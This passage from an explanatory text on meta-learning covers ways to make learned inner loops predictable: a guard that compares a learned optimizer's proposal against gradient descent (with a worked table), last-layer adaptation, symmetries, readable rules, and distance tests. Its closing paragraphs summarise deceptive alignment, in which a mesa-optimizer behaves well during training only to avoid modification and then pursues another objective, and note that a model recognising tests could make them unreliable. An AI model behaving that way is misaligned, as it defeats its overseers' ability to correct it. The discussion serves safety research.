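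### Guarding a learned optimizer

A designer can use a learned update rule where it works and fall back on a hand-written one elsewhere. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, do this by comparing the loss that each rule would produce. In its simplest form, each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. The learned optimizer proposes new weights $y$.
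2. Gradient descent proposes $z = w - \lambda\nabla F(w)$, where $w$ is the current weights, $F$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the step size.
3. The guard calculates $F(y)$ and $F(z)$.
4. If $F(y)$ is lower, the network moves to $y$. Otherwise, it moves to $z$.

Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-10)^2$, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The learned optimizer follows a crude rule learned from its training tasks and adds 3 to the weight at every step.

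| Current weight | Gradient descent's proposal (loss) | Learned proposal (loss) | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (40.50) | 3 (24.50) | 3 |
| 3 | 3.7 (19.85) | 6 (8.00) | 6 |
| 6 | 6.4 (6.48) | 9 (0.50) | 9 |
| 9 | 9.1 (0.41) | 12 (2.00) | 9.1 |
| 9.1 | 9.19 (0.33) | 12.1 (2.21) | 9.19 |

After five steps, gradient descent alone would have reached 4.10, while the learned optimizer alone would have reached 15 and continued past it. The guarded version reaches 9.19 and then approaches 10, because gradient descent does better in every later comparison.

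The guarantee comes from the comparison and doesn't depend on how the learned optimizer works. Let $\mu$ and $L$ be the smallest and largest curvature of a bowl-shaped loss, with $\mu$ above zero. If $\lambda$ is below $2/L$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at most

$$1-2\mu\lambda\left(1-\frac{\lambda L}{2}\right)$$

The guard accepts the learned proposal only when its loss is lower still, so the guarded learner shrinks the gap at least as fast. In the example, both curvatures are 1 and the factor is 0.81. (Vítků and colleagues print this factor with $\mu$ in the denominator. That appears to be an algebra slip, and it doesn't affect the conclusion that the gap shrinks to zero.)

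Neural networks rarely have bowl-shaped losses. For other smooth losses with a lower limit, the same reasoning shows that the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the network may settle on a poor solution. Faults in the hand-written rule also weaken the guard. If gradient descent's step is so large that the loss rises, the guard may accept a learned step that raises it almost as much.

For real networks, Vítků and colleagues let each rule take ten steps from the same weights, then compared the average losses on ten fresh batches. They needed several steps because their learned optimizer often increased the loss before reducing it. They averaged over several batches because noise otherwise made the guard switch back and forth.

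The learned optimizer was trained on MNIST digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Even on the same kind of problem, it was fast at first but diverged after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version kept improving. On points arranged in spirals, the guarded version eventually did much better than either the learned optimizer or gradient descent alone. On convolutional networks, the learned optimizer diverged. The guarded version avoided this by closely following gradient descent, so it gained almost nothing from the learned optimizer.

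Most of the guard's extra computation comes from running two optimizers and evaluating both results. Near a minimum, the two losses can differ by less than the noise in measuring them. This noise seems to have made the guarded version unstable after about 20,000 steps on one simple dataset, and using more steps and batches for each comparison fixed the instability. Adam often beat the guarded version in long runs, though using Adam as the fallback improved the guarded version's results.

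A similar guard might work for a frozen in-context learner. A designer could hold back some of the new task's examples, compare the frozen learner with an ordinary fitting method on them, and use whichever predicts better. With only five examples, the comparison would be very noisy. In reinforcement learning, the designer would have to try both policies in the environment, which takes time and may be dangerous.

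A guard of this kind can't detect a difference that the loss doesn't measure, so it would score the door-seeking agent and the red-seeking agent as equally good.

### Other ways to make the inner loop easier to predict

A black-box learner can handle familiar tasks with frozen weights and switch to gradient updates when it fails. Xiong and colleagues' results support this approach, since updates raised the scores of both black-box learners in every set of tasks. The difficulty is knowing when to switch. One option is to record the learner's error on each training task after a given number of examples, then start updating when its error on a new task, after the same number of examples, is higher than on 99% of training tasks. This would cause unnecessary updates on about 1% of familiar tasks, and it requires reliable labels or rewards.

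An inner learner is easier to predict when only its last layer adapts, because the features stay as they were in testing. With a standard classification loss and a small penalty on large weights, the last layer also has a single best solution for any set of examples. Gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches that solution from any starting point, so the result doesn't depend on the layer's learned starting weights. The drawback is that the frozen part, such as the features in ANIL or the policy in MIER, may not suit the new task.

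Building symmetries into an inner learner makes it easier to predict, because the symmetries hold whatever the outer loop learns. For a learner like SymLA with four observations and two actions, average performance on one arrangement of them predicts average performance on all 48. However, building in symmetries also slows learning on familiar tasks.

Designers can build in other properties the same way. Goldie and colleagues describe a learned version of PPO's penalty on large policy changes. All its inputs are zero when the policy hasn't changed, its network has no constant terms, and its final operation removes negative values. The penalty is therefore zero for an unchanged policy and never negative, whatever the network's weights. This limits the errors the outer loop can introduce, but the outer loop still learns how heavily to penalize large changes.

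A reader can calculate a short formula's output outside its training range by hand, but has to run a neural network to get its output. For example, if an update makes an action with advantage $A$ ten times as likely, PPO's penalty is $8.8A$, and the penalty that a language model proposed as a replacement is about $4.4A$.

Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's rules as the easiest to interpret, partly because they came with plain-text explanations. Formulas fitted to a trained network came second, because they often contained many unexplained constants. These ratings were the researchers' own judgement. Even a readable update rule can train a network that nobody understands.

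Xiong and colleagues tested learners on speeds and directions at increasing distances from training, which shows how quickly their ability to recover declines. In the navigation tasks, agents generally adapted worse to goals on the opposite side of the circle than to goals in a neighbouring quarter. But how far a task seemed from training did not always predict how well agents adapted. Agents trained to run at set speeds in one direction adapted quite well to running as far as possible in the other, and moving from the ant's body to the cheetah's was much easier than the reverse.

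Task length can also matter. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Designers should therefore vary several task properties separately, including length, although each one requires more testing.

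### From small systems to large ones

Most of the evidence for these choices comes from small systems, and much of it measures performance rather than predictability.

| Design choice | What becomes easier to predict | Main cost | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent as a last resort | The direction of correction after a failure | Detecting unfamiliar tasks, and more data | Simulated robots |
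| Limited adaptation | Which parts of the network can change | Tasks that need new features | Image classifiers, and language models with up to 8 billion weights |
| Built-in symmetries | Behaviour when inputs or actions change places | Slower learning on familiar tasks | Grid worlds and simple control problems |
| A guarded optimizer | Progress on the written loss | Extra computation and noisy comparisons | Networks with up to five convolutional layers |
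| Readable rules | The rule's output for any input | Weaker results in training, and trouble with many inputs | Small games and simulated robots |
| Tests at increasing distances | Where recovery starts to fail | Many test tasks and long adaptation runs | Simulated robots and small transformers |

The experiments on Gopher and on reversed labels show that large language models with frozen weights can use examples in unintended ways. They don't show that a model with a written inner loop would be more predictable at the same scale. They also don't show that these models are mesa-optimizers, because Shah and colleagues define a model's goal by its behaviour, whether or not the model represents that goal internally.

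Some of the guarantees carry over to larger networks. A symmetry holds at any size, and the guard's comparison works for any pair of proposals. But the guard's guarantee may cover less of what matters, because a guarded language model could get steadily better at predicting text while learning habits that the prediction loss doesn't measure.

Tests might also become less reliable if a model could recognise them. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training only to avoid modification, then pursues a different objective once it predicts that modification has ended. They call this deceptive alignment and present it as a theoretical possibility for systems more advanced than those of 2019. In their account, the model must expect modification to end eventually. Weights that keep changing during use might weaken that expectation. However, an inner loop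 like MAML's starts every task from the same weights, so its updates would not correct a bad objective stored in those weights.
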